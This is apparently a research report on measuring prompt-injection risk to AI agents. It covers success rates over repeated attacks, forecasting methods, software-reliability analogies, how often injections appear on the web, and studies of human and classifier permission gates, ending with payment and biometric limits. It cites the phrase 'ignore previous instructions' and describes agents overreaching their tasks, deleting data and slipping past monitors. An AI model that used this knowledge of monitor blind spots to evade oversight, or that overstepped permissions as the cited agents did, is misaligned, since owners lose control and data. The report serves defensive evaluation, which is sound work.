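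A gate makes the agent safer and reduces the testing needed. If the gate misses at most 10% of hijacked actions, the model only has to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 attempts with no successful hijack. Showing that the gate meets its 10% limit takes another 30 hijacked actions, all of them caught. That reduction in testing disappears if the gate tends to miss the same attacks that succeed against the model, and 30 actions are too few to show whether it does.

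### Why 200 attempts don't always succeed

The earlier formula for the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, assumes that the attempts are independent. The formula can be checked against Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives success rates per attempt and per scenario. The figures below are for models that reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

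| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Formula's prediction | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 0.29% | 10 | 2.9% | 2.06% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 6.40% | 10 | 48% | 18.77% |
| Sonnet 4.5, browser | 20.45% | 10 | 90% | 54.24% |

For Opus 4.6 in computer use, the formula predicts that attacks would succeed in 98% of scenarios within 20 attempts. After 200 attempts, more than a fifth of the scenarios, presumably three of the 14, still had no successful attack.

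The formula fails because it applies one average to scenarios that differ. Suppose attacks work 22.7% of the time in 11 scenarios and never in the other three. The average success rate per attempt is 17.8%, and with repeated attempts the share of scenarios with at least one success climbs quickly to 78.6% and stays there. Whenever scenarios differ and attempts within each one are independent, the formula overstates how many scenarios will have a successful attack. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise the actual number.

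The lower figure still isn't reassuring. An owner faces near-certain failure against this attacker if their agent resembles one of the 11 weak scenarios, but may be fairly safe if it resembles one of the other three. Results for each scenario would be far more useful to owners than the 78.6% average, which is the actual risk for hardly any of them. Even a scenario in which all 200 attempts failed could still have an attack success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt.

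### An attacker who searches

All these bounds apply only to attempts like the ones in the test. A pollster can generalize from a random sample of voters because the sample comes from the same population that votes in the election, but attackers don't have to choose their inputs from the tester's collection. They look for an input that works, and one may be enough.

The Opus 4.6 card gives a clear example of how a measured success rate depends on the attacker. Anthropic first tested the model in computer use, without extended reasoning, against an older version of Gray Swan's automated attacker. The attacker succeeded in 0.29% of attempts and 7.14% of scenarios, consistent with 8 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of 14 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.5% of attempts. A more cautious bound, counting scenarios instead of attempts, would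 be about 30%. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 20.0% of attempts and 85.7% of scenarios. Both bounds were much too low, and a larger sample of the old attacks would only have measured the old attacker's success rate more precisely. The stronger attacker for coding tasks later showed that bounds from older attacks were also too low for Opus 5.

Attackers can sometimes find an effective wording without a clever search. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword harmful questions 25 times each without trying to defeat any safeguard. Phi-4, a small open model, had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the most effective rewording. These were direct requests from a user, not injections,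 but an attacker who practises in private could exploit the same variation.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to get more out of small tests by modelling how the risk varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own success rate and assume that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If ASR(*n*) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in *n* attempts, the share at a larger number *N* is roughly

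ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The researchers estimate the exponent α from the test. When many requests rarely succeed, α is small and the curve rises slowly. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the result at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that comparing attacks on a single attempt can rank them wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another at first but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

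Fitting this curve to the two Opus 4.6 figures for computer use gives an α of about 0.29 and a forecast of 87% at 1,000 attempts. The simpler explanation, that three scenarios are immune, fits the same two figures but gives a forecast of 78.6% however long the attacker continues. Fourteen scenarios are too few to tell which is right. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case where the beta assumption failed because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail of others succeeded only rarely.

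A second approach extrapolates from the worst inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability *p* that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then use only the ten highest values. They rely on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods. In the far tail, −ln *p* for the riskiest query tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%, that factor is 0.75. The forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 is then about 2%, although no query in the test came near that.

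For requests about dangerous substances, the forecast from 900 test queries to 90,000 queries was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, it was too low in 34% of cases. Being within a factor of ten is good for this kind of forecast, but an owner who expected to lose $1,000 a year could lose $10,000. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues never tested it on a deployment more than a thousand times the size of the test.

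Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers by altering its internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then weighting each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. A quick test can greatly understate the risk. The open model Llama-3.1-8B appeared harmful on 1.6% of 313 questions when sampled once per question, and on 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per question.

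This technique requires access to the model's weights, so a developer could use it but most owners could not. Angell and colleagues applied it only to small open models answering one message at a time. All three methods could help a developer predict how often a known kind of attack will succeed at scale, but not what a new kind will do.

### An older argument about aircraft software

Engineers had much the same dispute about safety-critical software in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a period of perfect operation can justify. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, they showed that the chance of running for another *t* hours without failure, after *t*₀ hours without one, is

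*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only a 50% chance of running another thousand without failure. If the same reasoning applies to attacks instead of hours, an agent that has withstood 720 attacks has a 50% chance of withstanding the next 720 and about a 9% chance of withstanding the next 7,200.

An observer can start with more confidence than that, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the conclusion then depends mostly on that starting confidence. Someone who wants to believe in a million hours of operation after testing for a thousand must more or less have believed in it beforehand. A good track record adds little. If a developer's last eight models all met some limit, the same kind of reasoning gives a 90% chance that the ninth will, which cannot support a claim of 1 in 100,000.

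Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers aircraft software with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure, which is more than a million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines. Both papers also rejected the shortcut of combining several unreliable programs and multiplying their failure rates. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and proving that they don't takes as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. Multiplying the failure rates of an agent and its gate raises the same problem, since both may fail on the same inputs.

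Butler and Finelli conceded one exception, that a system may be testable if it receives inputs slowly and testers can run it much faster than real time. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, but it describes an agent well. The agent in the running example faces 100 attacks a year. If a simulated attack takes five minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent can get through 300,000 attacks in about 25 hours. The quantity of testing required, which was impractical for aircraft, is therefore practical for this agent.

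Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests possible, but argued that the doubt then shifts to whether the test setup and the grading program are trustworthy. This problem has already affected agent tests. Anthropic and Gray Swan had to correct grading errors in one injection benchmark, which changed the published figures. Even small doubts about the setup limit the failure rate that can be claimed. In their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggested conservatively assuming that the system fails whenever a key assumption is false. By that standard, an owner who is 99% sure that the test resembles real attacks can't claim a failure rate below 1%, no matter how many attempts the testers made.

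Some engineers took the 1993 papers as a reason to drop numerical claims altogether, arguing that demanding them invites self-deception. Others cited the papers in defence of certifying software by good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both positions, because deciding which practices are good enough means asking how often things fail. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show. Ashmore (2014) similarly argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

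That middle position seems right for agents too. A test can support the claim that a specified attacker succeeds at most 0.5% of the time, but not that attackers of every kind succeed at most once in 100,000 attempts. When the stakes require that stronger guarantee, the advice from 1993 was to design the surrounding system so that nothing depends on the software being that reliable. The same reasoning supports spending caps, approved payees and fixed plans for agents.

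### How often real attackers try

To calculate an expected loss, an owner also needs *s*, the share of tasks in which the agent encounters an attack, but there is little evidence of how large *s* is.

Google ran the broadest public search for injections, using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive supplied 2 to 3 billion pages a month, mostly from static sites such as blogs and forums, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google searched for known injection patterns, then removed false positives with Gemini and human reviewers, SecurityWeek reports. Most of what it found was crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a passage describing website authors who mostly seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Some pages tried to make a visitor's AI assistant delete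 every file on the computer, but Google thought such simple injections were unlikely to work.

The number of malicious pages is growing, however. Google's detections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to daily.dev. At that pace they would triple in a year, and an owner who based a limit on the February figure would need to make it three times as strict. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are also building tools for these attacks. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen injections in its monitoring data, including one meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. These findings and the payment fraud that Zscaler documented show that attackers are active, but not how often a typical agent will encounter an attack.

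Searches of this kind miss injections they aren't designed to detect. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) describes a scan of Common Crawl that started from 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants. The researchers call their result a lower bound because the scan could miss disguised text and text in other languages, and the archive contains few pages that require a login. About half of the confirmed injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page. Human visitors don't see these headers, and an agent may not receive them either.

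Counting pages that contain injections is also the wrong way to measure the threat. An injection on a page that no agent opens does no harm, while one in a popular software guide could reach thousands of agents in a day. Web scans also miss injections in emails, shared documents and payment descriptions, and the attack on bunq's assistant used a payment description. The attackers with the most to gain will probably send their instructions directly to the victim.

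Owners can partly fill this gap from their own records. If a scanner confirms 12 injections in 100,000 tasks, and tests suggest that it detects 60% of injections, the agent probably encountered about 20, or 2 in every 10,000 tasks. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the 60% figure, and injections that look like ordinary business text are the hardest to count.

### Evidence that would justify trusting a number

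The most important requirement is that the test use a fresh attacker who can practise on the same model and safeguards that the owner will use. Testers should report the attacker's attempts and hours of skilled work with the result, because it doesn't cover anyone willing to put in more effort.

Testers should use many scenarios, all of them unseen by the developer. On the cautious reading, showing that an attack success rate is below 0.5% takes 600 scenarios without a successful attack. Anthropic's published injection tests have had between 14 and 389 scenarios, so even a perfect result on the largest could only have shown a rate below about 0.8%. To support stricter limits, testers would do better to build more scenarios than to repeat the existing ones.

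Testers should also attack the product as people use it, with its actual tools, safeguards and fallback models. The 720 attempts used a browser connection that the testers built. It lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions, which probably made the test harder for the agents. In the coding tests, the fallback to an older model made the test easier for them.

Any change to the product, even a fix, calls for a new test. OpenAI had already released a new version of Codex's reviewer by the time Anthropic published its comparison. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo Research's attacks, auto mode caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failure can show it hasn't.

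Retests have to be large to detect such damage. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards in February 2026, false alarms fell 15-fold in real use. In tests on 389 scenarios, the number with a successful attack rose from 1 to 3 for Opus 4.6, from 4 to 6 for Opus 4.5 and from 6 to 8 for Sonnet 4.5, which raised the total from 11 to 17. The new safeguards may be slightly weaker, but if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about a third of the time.

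Incident records avoid many of these problems because they measure the whole product *s* × *a* × *m* at once, with real attackers and real tasks. The rule of three still applies, so a year without a successful attack is consistent with a true average of up to three a year. The owner in the running example can accept one $2,000 loss every two years, and would need six years without a successful attack to show that the agent meets that limit. If each success cost $1 million, it would take 3,000 years. Pooling records from a thousand similar owners would cut that to three years, provided the owners notice and report their losses and the attackers don't improve in the meantime.

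## Whether people or classifiers catch dangerous actions

Few owners can wait years for incident records, so for now most have to judge a gate by experiments. The largest experiment gave people and a classifier the same dangerous commands, and the classifier did far better. Smaller studies complicate that result. People have let through 24% to 86% of the actions they should have stopped, and one classifier has let through about 6% to 81%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the testers showed the reviewer and what they counted as dangerous.

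### One dangerous command in a long session

For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

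The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue can't explain all of this, because people approved about five in six of the dangerous commands early on. Perhaps they had learned to click through such prompts long before the study, or didn't care enough about the code to read them.

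The study also shows that a person adds very little behind a classifier. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. Requiring both to approve would therefore have missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for auto mode alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. People were thus more likely to miss the commands that the classifier missed, so multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how many commands get past both.

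Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. A bigger problem is that the testers had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. Someone whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully. The testers did know they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, though evidently not by much.

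The study also doesn't report a false alarm rate for either the people or the classifier. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode blocks far less than that in ordinary use, but comparing it fairly with people requires both rates from the same sessions. Anthropic's Cat Wu, quoted by Willison, had said that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", but a company that gives an agent access to its production systems can choose a reviewer who is better than average.

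### What people read before they click

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of single-action prompts a day. A plan describes the whole job, and users usually have an opinion about how they want it done. The 39% shows that these users will read and refuse requests they care about. It doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

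Many users let the agent take some actions without asking them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

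*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites three older findings about how people respond to security warnings. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) reported that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users paid attention to permission screens or understood them. But Akhawe and Felt (2013) found in a large field study of browser warnings that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

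Hossain and colleagues tested whether that last point holds for agents. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a permission prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

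Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, with 20 volunteers for each of four request designs. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the call reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth design arranged the same facts around one sentence about the consequence, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and volunteers approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from showing people the relevant facts, and the further drop from rearranging them could be chance.

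In the three user studies behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long logs of an agent's actions.

The better prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33 seconds to answer instead of 16, and people refused 14.2% of harmless requests instead of 8.3%, but it could still be well worth using. For the earlier agent that asks only before paying a new account, a $0.50 question is worth asking for payments above $5,000 if the checker is perfect. That threshold rises to about $37,000 with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers. With the 75.8% catch rate of the best design in Hossain and colleagues' study, it is about $6,600, or $13,200 if slower reading doubles the cost of each question.

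Those catch rates are probably higher than people would achieve in everyday use, because half of the requests were unsafe, and people who see unsafe requests that often will watch for them. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they are in real work.

### When the model asks and the person says yes

One attractive design has a classifier flag suspicious actions and a person decide on them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a similar design on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

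People who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the person. Those 10 included all 7 that overreached, but people in this group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, messages, deletion and private data. They blocked about 40% of the overreach, the lowest share of the three groups. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Permission tiers could have the same problem, since an "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be less careful.

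Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. But 35% allowed the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, and 32% allowed a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. Yan's study measures how strictly people keep an agent to its task. This is related to catching dangerous actions, but letting an agent exceed its task is easier to excuse than missing a danger.

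Noticing that an attacker has taken over the agent seems harder still. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of applications, with the help of an agent that an attacker had manipulated. People sensed a problem 8.6% of the time when they saw a static notice about risks, and 25% of the time when alerts interrupted their work.

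Interruptions worked best when checking was easy. In a cover letter task, the rate rose from 6% to 40%, while in an email task it rose only from 9% to 15%. The alerts also often increased trust in the agent among people who missed the attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they took how well the agent worked as a sign of how safe it was. This weakens the case for relying on experts to make human approval reliable, though these experts weren't working on their own systems.

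Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar pattern among 36 people programming with an agent. Participants were often confident while missing defects that produced no error, but they readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed. This suggests that an approval screen should run some of the checks itself. Before a deletion, for example, it could show that no backup exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also recommends that the prompt show whether an action can be undone.

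### The classifiers' own record

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that an overeager Claude had actually attempted. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees.

With only 52 cases, a result of 17% is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The sample also can't include harm that nobody noticed, and it includes some cases because an employee refused the action. People had already caught these dangers, so the set can't be used to compare people with the classifier. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

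The low false alarm rate matters for human reviewers as well as for the agent's speed. Suppose 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous. A person who reviews all 10,000 has to find one in a thousand. A person who reviews only what the classifier blocks sees about 48 actions, 8 of them dangerous. At one in six, reading each prompt makes sense, although the person never sees the two dangerous actions that the classifier missed. Yan's second group casts doubt on whether people would then refuse the right actions.

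In tests so far, attackers have lowered the classifier's catch rate less than one might fear. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it missed 7%. That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen with held-out ones. On the held-out attacks alone, the miss rate would have fallen to just under 8%, assuming it also started at 12%. Even 7% would be too high for the owner described earlier, whose coding agent fell for 12.80% of a strong attacker's attempts and who needed a gate that missed at most about 4%.

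Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of synthetic injections aimed at running hostile code or stealing data. The miss rate for injections rose to 9.8% when they included those that deleted or altered data, mainly because the reviewer classified those cases as not serious enough to stop. The 9.8% figure is the relevant one for an owner worried about irreversible actions.

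Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to attack both products, ran 720 attempts on each combination of model and settings. None succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access. Auto-review and its sandbox together therefore let through roughly 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, a far worse result than in OpenAI's own tests. This may be partly because some harmful browser actions never reached the reviewer.

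Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

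This is the only evidence here from people working on their own projects, and it favours the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises checking high-stakes production changes by hand, so the manual sessions may have contained more work that could cause serious harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often each mode leads to a flagged session.

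### An 81% miss rate

Auto mode did worst in a test by researchers with no connection to Anthropic. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 routine server-administration requests, such as cancelling old jobs or cleaning up stale branches. Many were deliberately vague about which jobs or branches the user meant. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes, 142 of which affected things it had no permission to touch. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the permitted changes.

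Anthropic's 17% and this 81% measure different things, as Ji and colleagues say. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from ordinary work, where a dangerous command often looks dangerous. In Ji's test, the forbidden target sat next to a permitted one that looked almost the same. More than a third of the changes were also of a kind that auto mode exempts from review by design. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the changes it did review, so the exemption explains only a small part of the gap.

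For the user, the gate made little difference. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without it and 32.8% with it.

Later work explains most of the remaining gap. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers missed 54% of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might have asked the agent to delete old files for certain tickets without mentioning that it should delete only the user's own files.

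Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request that named the owner, environment and project the user had in mind, and gave the reviewers the same actions again.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

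The figures for Claude Code rest on only 24 forbidden actions, of which it missed 10, 13 and 16 in three rounds with the original requests. The improvement is still far larger than the variation between rounds. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model did not reliably help. In Claude Code, misses fell only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts, and the software treats those refusals as blocks.

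Some of the remaining misses were judgement calls. Codex's reviewer often recognised that the user hadn't authorised an action but approved it anyway because the likely damage was small or reversible. That policy is defensible for temporary files but bad when a file is a colleague's only copy.

The statements helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Having the user state the limits at the start therefore worked better than having any of the reviewers check actions at the end. However, Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which few users would manage. The tests also involved no attackers, and a clearer request may do much less against an injection.

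The 81% is thus good evidence that classifiers can't tell what users meant but didn't say, though poor evidence that they can't recognise danger. It also suggests the best argument for human approval, which is that the user who asked for the cleanup knows whose files they meant, even if they never said so. Nobody has tested people who own the files on these 128 scenarios, and that comparison seems the most likely to favour people over classifiers.

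### A trial that could settle it

Supporters of human approval have in mind an expert who looks after the system, answers a few questions a day and can see what each action would do. None of these studies tested such a reviewer. A convincing trial would recruit database administrators, engineers and accountants who use agents on their own systems. Researchers independent of the agent's developer would run it and publish their plan beforehand. They would insert dangerous requests that couldn't run, as Anthropic did, but too rarely for reviewers to expect them.

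Researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups. The first would decide whether to approve each action. The second would do so only for irreversible actions, with a prompt naming the target, the consequence and whether a backup exists. The third would rely on a classifier, and the fourth would review only the actions a classifier selects. For each group, the researchers should report false alarms, time spent and how many people switched the gate off.

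Such a trial is feasible, because distinguishing a miss rate of 11% from one of 5% takes about 320 planted requests per group. That is 40 experts per group, each receiving one request a week for eight weeks. The trial would need somewhat more requests if some people are consistently more careful than others. A longer trial would be better, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually wears down the abilities that oversight needs.

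If experts who were asked a few good questions a day missed 5% or less of dangerous actions, owners would have a strong reason to require a person's approval for every irreversible action. If they still missed a third, as Yan's first group did even without the airport call, owners should ask people only about decisions that depend on something only the user knows.

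## How payments, phone locks and safety engineering set numerical limits

Payment companies, phone makers and chemical plants had to decide how much failure to accept long before anyone had to for AI agents. European payment companies may skip a security check only while their measured fraud rate stays below a legal ceiling. Phone makers may let a fingerprint release an app's protected keys only if fakes rarely fool the sensor in tests. Plant engineers decide how often an accident would be tolerable, then calculate how often a safety system may fail. The payment rule is the closest model for an agent that spends money, but it is too slow to stop an attack that someone can copy to thousands of agents in an afternoon.

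### A fraud ceiling that falls as the payment grows

Strong customer authentication, the standard check on payers in EU law, requires at least two of three things: something the payer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The check produces a single-use code. For an online payment, the code is valid only for one amount and one payee, so it gives the same protection as an approval bound to a single tool call.

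The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks and other payment providers skip this check for some low-risk payments. One exemption depends on the provider's own record. The provider's fraud rate for that type of remote payment must be no higher than the ceiling for the amount:

| Largest payment without the check | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
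|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.03% can therefore skip the check only for payments up to €250. No provider can use this exemption above €500, however low its fraud rate. The provider also has to analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or a known fraud pattern.

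These ceilings roughly follow the expected-loss reasoning of the stakes view. If fraud were spread evenly over payments of all sizes, a card provider at its ceiling would lose an average of 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. The permitted loss is about the same at the two lower limits and smaller at the top one.

A provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments of that type over 90 days by the value of all remote payments of that type in the same period. One fraud of €5,000 therefore counts as much as fifty of €100. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money.

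The total includes payments that went through the check, so it can hide a high fraud rate among those that didn't. Suppose a provider handles €100 million in a quarter and skips the check on €10 million of it. If fraud takes 0.6% of the unchecked payments and 0.05% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.105%. That is low enough for the €100 exemption, even though the rate for unchecked payments is more than four times the permitted rate. Providers have to record the rates separately, but the ceiling applies to the total. An agent's owner should apply the ceiling to unreviewed actions alone, because those show what happens without review.

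A provider whose fraud rate exceeds a ceiling must immediately tell its regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the ceiling for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can start again after one quarter at or below the ceiling. Auditors examine the method and the figures every year, and an outside auditor must do so in the first year and at least every three years after that. New users of the exemption got no grace period, since the European Banking Authority (EBA) said in reply to an enquiry that providers needed a qualifying fraud rate on the day the rules took effect in September 2019.

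These figures still apply, but EU negotiators agreed on a successor, the new Payment Services Regulation, in November 2025. A lawyer interviewed by Ifrim (2026) in July described the texts as about to be adopted. Zammit and Savona report that the compromise text keeps strong customer authentication and clarifies the exemptions. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected this to happen in the first half of 2028, with new technical standards on authentication and exemptions due a year after entry into force. Those standards could change the ceilings.

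Payment fraud resembles attacks on agents most importantly because the people behind it adapt. A fraudster who finds a working method can also use it on many victims at once. The ceiling still works fairly well because, like an incident record, it covers the money that real criminals took, by whatever method. The €500 limit keeps each unchecked loss small, and customers tend to complain when money disappears from their accounts.

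The owner of a single agent has far less data. A business that makes 1,000 payments a quarter would need more than seven years without any fraud to show that its fraud rate is below 0.01%, so small businesses would have to pool their records.

### What a phone lets a 7% failure rate unlock

Google used to judge fingerprint and face unlock on Android partly by the false acceptance rate, which measures how often a randomly chosen stranger can unlock the phone. Mohan (2018) explained in *Better Biometrics in Android P* that this rate doesn't account for attackers, such as a thief with a copy of the owner's fingerprint. Google therefore added the spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts in which a fake, such as a photo or a moulded fingerprint, unlocks the phone.

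Android's top biometric class allows a random stranger to get in about once in 50,000 attempts, but it allows a fake to succeed up to 7% of the time, which is 3,500 times as often. An agent's error rate on ordinary tasks could be just as poor a guide to its resistance to injection.

The current rules for Android phones sort sensors into three classes, based on the spoof acceptance rate and how well the phone protects the sensor's data from tampering.

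| Class | Highest share of fakes accepted | What it may authorise | When the phone asks for a PIN or password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | Unlocking the phone, confirming identity in apps, releasing apps' protected keys | At least every 72 hours |
| 2 | 20% | Unlocking the phone, confirming identity in apps | At least every 24 hours, and after 4 idle hours or 3 failed attempts |
| 1 | 30% | Unlocking the phone | As for Class 2 |

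The protected keys matter most for irreversible actions, because an app can require one before it authorises a payment. A Class 2 face sensor can unlock the phone but can't release that key.

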